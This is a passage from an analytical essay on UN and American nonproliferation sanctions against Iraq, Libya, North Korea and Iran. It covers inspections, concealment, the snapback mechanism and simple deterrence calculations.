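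Whenever inspectors found something Iraq had not declared, Iraq admitted to that item and no more, a habit American officials called "cheat and retreat". In November 1993 it accepted permanent monitoring of its factories, hoping that the UN Security Council would lift sanctions at once. France and Russia wanted to reward such steps one at a time, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to press the Council to lift sanctions, then backed down.

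In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and told UN inspectors and American intelligence what he knew. Iraq no longer had much to hide, so officials packed documents and equipment into a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The CIA later recognised this as a genuine attempt to come clean, but the papers described work on biological bombs and warheads that UNSCOM had not suspected. Inspectors therefore took the confession as proof of how well Iraq could lie, and opened a new inquiry into its methods of concealment.

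In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes how both further revelations and further denials made sanctions relief unlikely for Iraq. Saddam also had trouble controlling his officials, some of whom were afraid to disclose information even when he had authorised them to. A state with a long record of cheating may therefore look guiltiest to a coalition just when it starts telling the truth.

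### How much a state can afford to show

Iraq had another reason to keep inspectors out of certain buildings, since inspectors who learn whether a state is arming also learn how to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses this problem to explain why states that fear secret cheating do not agree to inspections thorough enough to rule it out. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it learns to attack than keep the peace.

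In the single gamble, for example, if the gain from cheating is 2 and the penalty is 5, the chance of detection, q, must be at least 0.4 to deter cheating. Suppose that peace is worth 3 to the inspecting state and an attack is worth 1 + 4q, because better monitoring also reveals better targets. The inspecting state will keep the peace only if q is no more than 0.5, so an agreement can work with q between 0.4 and 0.5. If an attack is worth 1 + 6q, the upper limit falls to about 0.33. The monitoring needed to deter cheating would then expose the inspected state to attack, so no agreement is possible.

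Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Whether they can agree therefore depends largely on what else inspectors would see. In the 1920s, foreign spies could count battleships without inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which British ministers refused because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies the country had. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem in their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. They limited permanent monitoring of production, and the Americans devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

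In Iraq, weapons inspections could also expose secrets about Saddam's personal security. The presidential palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and Saddam lived in them. The security organisation that concealed the weapons programmes also supplied his bodyguards. Meanwhile, the CIA was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and it reportedly placed agents in inspection teams and used their visits to contact plotters. Coe and Vaynman note that almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved such sites, and that Saddam and his ministers discuss the danger on the tapes.

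This is good evidence for the theory, but it fits 1996 to 1998 better than the years before. Between 1991 and 1995 Iraq lied mostly about old factories, imports and biological agents, which had little to do with Saddam's personal safety. Pauly's explanation, that Iraq feared punishment for what it confessed, accounts for those lies more directly.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors could have proved that Iraq had no weapons. They say the UN could have covered the whole country with inspectors for far less than the cost of the war, and that the Iraq Survey Group did roughly this after the invasion. But the survey group could also question captured officials and read their files, which no government still in power would have allowed. In principle, a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying would avoid this problem. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but it had American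 spies in its ranks, which made later promises of neutral monitoring harder to believe.

### Relief that required a new government

In March 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said the UN should not lift sanctions even if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and called for a successor to Saddam's regime. Her position contradicted paragraph 22 of Security Council Resolution 687. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it official US policy to support the removal of Saddam's government.

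Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Suppose the embargo did him 5 units of harm, and the inspectors did 1 more by exposing his security arrangements. If he expelled them, the harm would be 5. If he admitted them, and this had a probability p of ending the embargo, the expected harm would be 1 + 5(1 − p), so he should admit them only if p was above 0.2. A target need not be sure of relief to cooperate, but it must think relief reasonably likely. Saddam refused even though he expected air strikes, so he must have thought the chance of relief was very small.

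Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, relented in November when the United States and Britain threatened to attack, and then obstructed the inspectors again. At a meeting, Saddam assured his colleagues that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw". The inspectors left about a week later, in December, just before four days of American and British bombing that failed to bring them back.

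Saddam Hussein readmitted inspectors in November 2002, when an American invasion looked likely. Their chief, Hans Blix, recalled an "almost frantic" effort by Iraqi officials to find evidence for the inspectors. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) suggests that Saddam thought the Americans must already know he had no weapons, and that he had assurances from Russia and France that they would block UN approval for an attack. The United States invaded without UN approval in March 2003.

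Historians disagree about whether proof of disarmament could have prevented the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into a security school, who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, who think it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro take the security view on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, arguing that the United States went to war mainly to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. If they are right, better monitoring might have prevented the war. But Bush told senators in March 2002 that he was going to remove Saddam, and said privately a year later that American troops would go in even if Saddam left the country, so no inspection could have satisfied him.

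MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) noted that the United States was the only member of the Security Council whose official policy was regime change in Iraq. The other members could have kept their side of Resolution 687 only if the United States had agreed.

There was a case for keeping the sanctions to deny Iraq the means to rearm. Oil money would have helped Saddam if that was his aim, and Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser during the Gulf War, said in 2003 that the embargo had worked because Iraq never rebuilt its army. But an embargo meant to keep a country weak gives its government no reason to comply.

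### Libya's bargain

Libya came under UN sanctions for terrorism. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. Britain and the United States accused two Libyan intelligence agents. When Muammar Gaddafi's government refused to hand them over, the Security Council banned flights and arms sales to Libya in 1992. A year later it froze Libyan funds abroad and banned exports of some oil equipment to the country, but it never stopped Libya from selling oil. The United States had imposed its own, broader sanctions in the 1980s.

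By 1997 African and Arab governments were calling for an end to the UN sanctions. As support faded, Britain and the United States offered to try the two suspects in the Netherlands under Scottish law. Gaddafi feared that the trial was a step towards overthrowing him. Jentleson and Whytock report in *Who "Won" Libya?* that he agreed only after UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and South Africa's president, Nelson Mandela, passed on promises that the trial would not be used to overthrow him. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and the Council suspended its sanctions.

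American sanctions remained, and officials told Libya that lifting them depended on its weapons programmes. Pauly thinks this division was essential because Libya could now win separate relief for each concession, whereas Iraq had faced a single embargo for all the demands made of it.

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles and admit inspectors. The following month, American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of material to Tennessee, including uranium hexafluoride, centrifuge parts and drawings of a nuclear warhead. In March a ship took away about 1,000 tons more, including Libya's longest-range Scud missiles. Libya also crushed more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs, but it had destroyed only about half of its mustard gas when civil war broke out in 2011.

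### Sanctions, the Iraq war and the *BBC China*

Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq with persuading Libya to disarm. Martin Indyk, a former negotiator for Clinton, answered that Libya had offered to end its weapons programmes in secret talks in 1999, four years before the invasion.

| Date | Pressure on Libya | What Libya did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | UN sanctions approaching | Hinted at giving up its nuclear programme, and got a cool reply |
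| 1999 | UN sanctions suspended, American ones still in force | Offered to end its weapons programmes, but kept buying centrifuges |
| 2001–2002 | American threats after the attacks of 11 September | Paid A. Q. Khan's smuggling network $100–200 million for an enrichment plant |
| March 2003 | Invasion of Iraq about to begin | Approached British intelligence |
| October 2003 | Ship carrying centrifuge parts intercepted | Let British and American experts visit its weapons sites |
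| December 2003 | Saddam captured | Hesitated, then announced the deal |

Sanctions gave Gaddafi a reason to bargain. In 2003 Libya produced half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and it needed foreign investment to recover. But sanctions did not make a deal urgent, because Libya's oil revenue had doubled since 1998 and it had bought most of its nuclear equipment while under sanctions.

The effect of the Iraq war is harder to assess. Libya made its approach just before the invasion, which was widely expected, so fear probably affected the timing. Yet three rounds of talks between April and August achieved little, and Gaddafi suspected a trap. He nearly abandoned the deal after seeing Saddam's capture on television, but kept to it after British Prime Minister Tony Blair telephoned him. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that force was a factor, but probably not the most important one.

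The interception had the quickest visible effect. In early October British and American officials diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to the Italian port of Taranto and found centrifuge parts on board. On 7 October a British officer told the Libyans what the two governments knew, and technical experts arrived twelve days later. Libya could no longer deny that it was trying to enrich uranium, so it had less to lose by admitting it. Kamil's defection had put Iraq in the same position, but this time Britain and the United States were ready to accept the confession. They had promised repeatedly not to seek regime change, and the White House had kept the talks secret from officials who wanted it.

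### After the reward

The United States lifted most of its remaining sanctions on Libya in September 2004. For about seven years afterward, Libya was an example of a state that had disarmed and received what it had been offered.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces fought back. *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (2016) cites the UN Secretary-General's statement on 25 February that more than 1,000 people had been killed. On 17 March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed government forces for seven months, and rebels killed Gaddafi in October. Alan Kuperman argues in the Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* (2013) that NATO mainly wanted to overthrow Gaddafi, even if that meant more harm to Libyans, and that its intervention made the war last about six times as long.

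The 2003 deal concerned weapons and did not promise to protect Gaddafi from his own people. A ruler deciding whether to disarm may not care about the distinction, since r, the chance of suffering despite complying, rises either way. North Korea has cited Libya as a reason to keep its weapons. Gaddafi may have given up less protection than this reasoning implies. Estimates in 2003 that Libya could build a warhead by 2007 overstated its capability, and its engineers had struggled even to assemble the equipment they bought.

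### Does one broken promise spoil the next threat?

In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller thinks that cases like these are weakening the threat of American sanctions, because governments no longer expect relief if they comply. His examples include Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 despite evidence that Iran was keeping its nuclear agreement. He suggests giving Congress a say in such deals so that it has less reason to undermine them, using export credits to speed up relief, and sometimes lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons.

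Libya itself is a reason to doubt that the damage is so general. It gave up its programmes nine months after the United States invaded Iraq, which had already disarmed. Iran made its nuclear agreement in 2015, less than four years after Gaddafi's death. Both governments distrusted Washington, but direct talks and specific promises reassured them enough to take the risk. Broken promises also weaken severe threats less than mild ones, because a severe penalty can make compliance worthwhile despite some distrust. If the gain from cheating is 2 and q is 0.8, complying is better than cheating until r reaches 0.6 with a penalty of 10, but only until r reaches 0.4 with a penalty of 5.

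Miller's examples are also all American adversaries that already had weapons programmes under way. Friendly states that have never started one have decades of evidence that Washington leaves such states in peace, and his own research suggests that the threat of sanctions works mainly on them. His warning is sound for adversaries, but his remedy has drawbacks. If the United States lifted sanctions over terrorism or repression to reward nuclear restraint, a government could use a weapons programme to escape punishment for both. Washington could also have kept Gaddafi's trust in 2011 by refusing to help the rebels, but that would have left him free to treat them as he liked.

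## North Korea: sanctions that did not stop a bomb

The Security Council acted too late on North Korea, whereas it had kept sanctions on Iraq for years after Iraq disarmed. Inspectors found signs of hidden plutonium in 1992, but the Council imposed no economic sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. It did not ban the country's main exports until 2016 and 2017.

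### The missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997) cites reports that the Soviet Union had made this a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived. North Korea was already building its own reactor at Yongbyon, similar to those in which Britain had made plutonium for its first warheads, and around 1987 it began building a plant there to extract plutonium from spent fuel. The reactor ran on natural uranium that North Korea processed itself, so no foreign supplier could stop it by withholding fuel.

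North Korea took more than six years to accept inspections that the NPT required within eighteen months. In May 1992 it showed the IAEA less than 100 grams of plutonium and claimed to have extracted it all in a single operation. Extraction leaves liquid waste whose make-up should match that of the plutonium, but the samples did not match. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had extracted more than it admitted, but could not tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. American satellite images showed two camouflaged buildings that looked like waste stores. North Korea called them military installations, refused to let inspectors in, and on 12 March 1993 gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

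The IAEA reported the violation to the Security Council, which invited North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. In June the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect. A year later North Korea unloaded the reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer determine how much plutonium it had made. The United States then proposed increasingly heavy sanctions, and North Korea repeated its warning that sanctions would mean war.

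### A freeze in exchange for reactors

Former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994 and returned with the outline of a deal. The United States and North Korea signed it that October as the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors it was building, and eventually dismantle them. An American-led consortium would supply two power reactors worth about $4 billion, and the United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil in the meantime. Inspectors could monitor the freeze but would have to wait at least five years to see the suspected waste stores.

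The freeze probably achieved more than any later sanction, though critics complained that the United States was paying North Korea to stop doing what it should never have started, and that other states would copy North Korea. Fischer notes that one of the unfinished reactors, due for completion in 1995, could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. That would have been enough for 35 to 70 by the end of 2002, but North Korea never finished the reactor. The promised power reactors would also have run on imported fuel, which suppliers could have cut off.

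The bargain broke down in October 2002, when the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, though North Korea later denied it. The consortium, which had poured the first reactor's concrete only that August, stopped the oil shipments. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea announced on 12 December that it was ending the freeze, then cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out.

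Stopping the oil was the kind of restorative penalty Iklé thought weak, and it also freed North Korea from its own commitments. North Korea could now extract the plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods that had been stored at Yongbyon since 1994, enough for perhaps half a dozen bombs.

### The withdrawal clause

A state that leaves the NPT under Article X must give three months' notice and state its reasons, but it alone judges whether those reasons are good enough. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. NPT members have never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February, and the Council took no action.

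Critics of the withdrawal clause object that a state can acquire nuclear technology as a trusted member and then leave with it. This is only partly true of North Korea. It began building its reactor in 1979, six years before it joined the treaty, but it built the reprocessing plant as a member and used the years without full inspections to extract plutonium. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state that leaves remains responsible for violations it committed as a member, and encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take their equipment back. Even with that right, suppliers could have recovered little from Yongbyon, because North Korea had built the important plants itself.

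### What each round cut off

North Korea tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017, and the UN Security Council responded to each with new sanctions. It added others after long-range missile tests.

| Date | What North Korea had tested | Main new restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | First nuclear device | Imports of heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries |
| June 2009 | Second device | All arms exports and most arms imports |
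| March 2013 | Third device | Cash transfers and banking that could help the weapons programmes |
| March 2016 | Fourth device | Coal and iron exports, with an exemption for people's "livelihood" |
| November 2016 | Fifth device | Coal exports above 7.5 million tons a year; copper, nickel, silver and zinc exports |
| August 2017 | Intercontinental missiles | All exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
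| September 2017 | Sixth device | Textile exports; new work permits abroad; refined oil above 2 million barrels a year |
| December 2017 | Longer-range missile | Refined oil above 500,000 barrels a year; machinery imports; all work abroad after 2019 |

Before 2016, the Council's sanctions mainly targeted the weapons programmes and the leaders' finances. *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) observes that North Korea adapted by finding loopholes and other sources of foreign money. Later rounds of sanctions banned goods that had made up 88 percent of its exports. KOTRA, South Korea's trade agency, estimates North Korea's trade each year, and Aju Daily, The Japan Times (2019) and The Korea Times (2026) have reported its figures. The 2016 figures were calculated from the percentage changes in Aju Daily's report.

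| Year | Exports | Imports |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.82 billion | $3.71 billion |
| 2017 | $1.77 billion | $3.78 billion |
| 2018 | $0.24 billion | $2.60 billion |
| 2025 | $0.47 billion | $2.66 billion |

China accounted for about 95 percent of this trade in 2017, so the sanctions worked only as well as China enforced them. For a time, China enforced them strictly. William Brown, writing for the Korea Economic Institute of America, reports that China's imports from North Korea fell by 88 percent in 2018.

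Kim and colleagues estimated the damage from satellite images of North Korea at night, comparing counties that made banned goods with counties that did not. They then used a model of the whole economy to calculate that the sanctions had cut manufacturing output by 12.9 percent and real income by 15.3 percent. These figures are rough, because the actual changes in each county were on average only about a fifth as large as the model predicted. Prices of banned imports rose 38 percent on average, but not in Pyongyang, where the ruling elite live.

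### Why the threats failed

SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that North Korea has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026), South Korea's defence minister gave a range of 80 to 120 nuclear weapons in August 2026 but later attributed it to a private institute.

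If the single gamble includes both the risk of being punished despite complying (r) and the chance of success (s), a penalty deters when (q − r)F is at least s(T − C). The values of q, F, s and r all favored North Korea.

North Korea's artillery lowered q, the chance that the heaviest penalty, an American attack, would be carried out. Seoul, a city of more than nine million people, lies within 60 kilometres of the border, in range of North Korean guns and rockets. The Pentagon planned a strike on Yongbyon in 1994 but feared that it would start a war. Suppose the bomb is worth 4 to North Korea's government and an attack would mean a loss of 20. A one-in-four chance of an attack would deter the government, since the expected loss is 5. If it puts the chance at one in twenty, the expected loss is only 1, which is too small to deter it.

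China kept F low. It feared that a North Korean collapse would send refugees across its border and could bring American troops up to it, and it preferred a nuclear neighbour to a collapsed one. It voted for sanctions but insisted on exemptions, and it kept supplying crude oil. Kim and colleagues calculate that a ban on all trade would have cut manufacturing output by 43.7 percent, more than three times the effect of the actual sanctions. *International Isolation and Regional Inequality* finds that during earlier rounds of sanctions, trade with China offset other countries' restrictions. Suppose a full embargo would cause North Korea a loss of 6, China's exemptions reduce that to 3, and North Korea is 80 percent sure that sanctions will follow a test. The expected loss from sanctions is then 2.4 instead of 4.8. Adding 1 for the risk of an attack gives 3.4, which is less than the 4 it gains.

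The withdrawal clause raised s, North Korea's chance of success. If North Korea had needed to finish a bomb in secret while inspectors lived at Yongbyon, it might have had only an even chance. Its expected gain would then have been 2, and an expected loss of 3.4 would have deterred it. Once it could claim a legal right to send the inspectors home and work openly, it was almost certain to succeed.

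American hostility raised r. In January 2002 President Bush included North Korea in an "axis of evil" with Iraq and Iran, and fourteen months later he invaded Iraq. If North Korea saw a one-in-five chance that the same sanctions would continue even if it disarmed, the deterrent falls by another 0.6. Libya's fate later gave North Korea another reason for doubt.

### How the coalition came apart

The Council passed all these sanctions resolutions unanimously from 2006 to 2017, but China and Russia vetoed the next one in May 2022. Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier and soon needed ammunition. It has since received artillery shells, ballistic missiles and troops from North Korea, despite having voted for the 2009 ban on North Korean arms exports. Jones reports in *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China* that Russia has provided oil, food and weapons technology in return. The United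 States had excused Pakistan in 1981 for a similar reason, but Russia went further by becoming North Korea's customer and, under a 2024 treaty, its ally.

The sanctions have no end date, so Russia could not lift them alone. But it could end the panel of experts that investigated violations, because the Security Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. The Council set up the eight-member panel in 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. On 28 March 2024, thirteen members voted to renew the mandate, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal.

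The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records the debate. The American delegate said the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations, and the South Korean delegate compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". Russia called the panel a weapon of the West and objected to sanctions without an end date. That objection was reasonable after Iraq, but Russia proposed that all the sanctions expire after a year. Any permanent member could then have ended them by vetoing their renewal. Under snapback, the rule the Council adopted for Iran, a veto brings sanctions back.

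In October 2024 the United States and ten partners, including South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN. Russia cannot veto its work, but the team relies on its members' intelligence and public sources, and can only publish what it finds. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that workers abroad earned the North Korean government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, roughly equal to or more than all its recorded exports. Most of the workers were in China. Others were in Russia, where some made military drones and the government gave workers student visas to disguise them as students. Better evidence could do little to raise q while China and Russia, the two least willing pivotal members, were helping North Korea break the rules.

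Other limits have weakened too. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea exported 1.5 million tons of banned coal in 2025 and imported more than seven times the permitted amount of refined oil, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea continues UN sanction violation*. The oil estimate amounts to at least 3.5 million barrels. Asiapress gives a figure of 4.5 million for 2017, before the strictest cap. Jones reports that the economy grew by 3.5 percent in 2025 and has passed its 2017 level, though the price of rice rose fivefold in two years. Monthly trade with China reached an eight-year high in April 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026), and President Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June.

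The sanctions remain legally in force. The Council's sanctions committee amended an entry on its list in November 2026, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). In October, eleven countries and the European Union called for continued enforcement. North Korea dismissed their statement as a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

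### Slower and more expensive?

Defenders of the sanctions argue that they slowed the programme and made it more costly. The second claim is well supported. North Korea's recorded exports in 2025 were still only a sixth of their 2016 level, and its illegal coal exports were a fifth of the amount the Council had allowed in late 2016. It has had to replace legal trade with smuggling, confiscated wages and theft, including about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency that its hackers stole from a single exchange in February 2025. Seeing what the bomb has cost North Korea may help to deter other governments, although the country's economic system would have kept it poor anyway.

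The evidence that sanctions slowed the programme is weaker. North Korea stopped testing nuclear devices after September 2017, just as the heaviest sanctions took effect, but that November its leader, Kim Jong Un, declared his nuclear force complete. SIPRI estimated that North Korea had 10 to 20 warheads that year, and the arsenal has at least tripled since. Without sanctions it might have grown faster, because the government would have had more money and easier access to foreign parts. But the Council could not cut off the uranium, which North Korea mines at home.

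Sanctions did give the United States something to bargain with. In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon if President Trump lifted the main sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Trump wanted more and refused. According to *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening* (Cole, 2026), the United States still insists that North Korea give up all its weapons before it receives any concessions. Edward Howell, a North Korea expert whom Cole interviewed, thinks Kim would now agree to talks only if Washington accepted his country as a nuclear state. Russian arms orders and Chinese trade are reviving North Korea's economy, so Kim has less reason to give up Yongbyon than he had in 2019.

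## Iran: sanctions that return by default, and air strikes

Almost nine years before Russia vetoed the expert panel on North Korea, the Security Council adopted a rule for Iran, known as snapback, that let a permanent member veto the continued lifting of sanctions but not their return. Britain, France and Germany invoked it in August 2025, and Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions had returned. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's main enrichment plants, and in February 2026 they went to war with Iran again.

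### Oil, banks and a computer worm

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970 and denies wanting a bomb. In 2002 an exile group revealed an enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz without telling the IAEA. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and by 2010 the Council had passed the six resolutions described in the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*. They required Iran to stop enriching uranium and restricted its trade in arms, missiles and nuclear equipment, but did not ban its oil sales.

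The United States and the European Union imposed their own sanctions on Iran's oil. Under an American law of December 2011, a foreign bank that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank could lose access to the American financial system, unless its home country was substantially reducing purchases of Iranian oil. SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment instructions, disconnected many Iranian banks in March 2012, and the EU stopped buying Iranian oil that July. The American law was the kind of secondary penalty that could keep the nine punishers together, and the United States was large enough to start it alone. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, and its currency lost more than half its value.

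Iran kept adding centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and by 2013 it had about 19,000, roughly twice as many as in 2010. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted, and an interim agreement followed in November. Sanctions helped bring about the agreement, but the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran stop all enrichment, a demand Iran had refused for seven years.

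Sabotage had less effect. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, took over the equipment that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz. It changed their speed until they broke, while showing operators recordings of normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges over the preceding months, but Ivanka Barzashka argued in a 2013 article in *The RUSI Journal* that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the same period.

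### A year's warning

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. In return for relief from nuclear sanctions, it accepted these limits.

| | Before the talks succeeded | Under the deal | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich | 10 years |
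| Highest enrichment | 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | Enriching | No enrichment | 15 years |

Iran also removed the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium, and let inspectors monitor its uranium supply and centrifuge production. American negotiators wanted to extend Iran's breakout time, here the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year.

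The one-year breakout time can be roughly reconstructed. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. One bomb needs about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which takes about 5,400 units to make from natural uranium. The enriched uranium Iran could keep already represented about 900 of those units. Iran's basic centrifuge does about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them would need about a year to do the remaining 4,500. That would have given the other parties time to find a violation and agree on a response, though perhaps not enough time for new sanctions to hurt. Critics objected that the limit on centrifuges would expire after ten years and the breakout time would then shrink again.

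### Turning the veto around

In the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), the American delegate called the snapback system a response to non-compliance. Resolution 2231 sets it out in these steps:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
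2. If no Council member has proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on it within 30 days of the notification. Like any other substantive resolution, it needs nine votes and no veto.
4. If it fails, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Any of the six powers could give notice, including Germany, which has no veto. The state that gave notice could stop the sanctions from returning by telling the Council that the problem had been solved.

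Normally a patron on the Security Council can protect a violator by vetoing new sanctions. Under snapback, sanctions return if the Council does nothing, so Russia could not use its veto to block them. Just Security calls this a veto-proof path to restoring the restrictions.

Suppose inspectors catch a violation 80 percent of the time, the violator's patron would veto new sanctions nine times out of ten, and full sanctions would do the violator 6 units of harm. Under the normal rules, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.48. Snapback removes the veto. If the patron keeps trading with the violator despite the restored sanctions, the harm may fall to 3 units, but the expected penalty is still 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, which is enough to deter a state that would gain 2 by cheating.

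The rule also makes it easier to punish a state that complies, because the notifying state needs only to believe there has been a violation, and the resolution appoints no one to judge whether there was. In the example, deterrence fails if there is more than about a 13 percent chance that a hostile participant will bring the sanctions back even if the state complies. Russia and China got an end date in return for accepting the rule. If nobody invoked snapback by 18 October 2025, the Council would close the Iranian case for good, an assurance Iraq never had.

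Snapback was also hard to use more than once. Iran had said in advance that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal, and the resolution recorded this. The other parties therefore had good reason to save snapback for a violation serious enough to justify losing the whole agreement.

### Punished while complying

Iran was complying with the deal when it faced the first large penalty. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, objecting that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The IAEA was still certifying Iran's compliance in February 2019, according to *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231*.

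Trump did not need the Security Council, because foreign companies would not risk losing the American market. Britain, France and Germany wanted to keep the deal alive and set up a company to handle trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods. By late 2019 Iran's oil exports had fallen below half a million barrels a day by most estimates. One government had raised *r*, the chance of punishment despite compliance in the deterrence formula, close to one against the wishes of the rest of the coalition.

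Iran waited a year and then began to break the limits one at a time.

| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300 kg stock and enriched to 4.5% |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Dropped all limits on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% |
| February 2021 | Ended the deal's extra inspections |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% |

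Like Schelling's salami tactics, each of these steps was too small to make the Europeans give up the deal, but Iran announced the steps and offered to reverse them in return for sanctions relief. The two largest increases in enrichment followed attacks. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent days after gunmen killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, and Iran went to 60 percent days after an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran probably also wanted leverage in its talks with the Biden administration, but those talks failed to revive the deal.

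In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to invoke snapback. It argued in a letter to the Security Council (United Nations, 2020) that the resolution named the United States as a participant and so gave it a fixed right to invoke snapback even after leaving the deal. Nearly all the other members disagreed, including Britain and France, and the Council's president took no action. Washington announced that the UN sanctions were back, but hardly any states enforced them. Even an automatic penalty depends on other states agreeing that it was validly triggered.

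By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Reaching 60 percent had taken about 99 percent of the work needed to turn natural uranium into weapons-grade material. Even the 5,060 basic centrifuges allowed by the deal could have enriched enough of this stockpile for one bomb in about five days, and Iran now had many more machines, some of them much faster. Snapback was supposed to restore sanctions before Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, but its 30-day process now took longer than that. Iran would still have needed months to turn the uranium into a usable weapon.

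### Twelve days in June

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026). The United States, which had been negotiating with Iran, joined the attack on 21 June, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting ended on 24 June.

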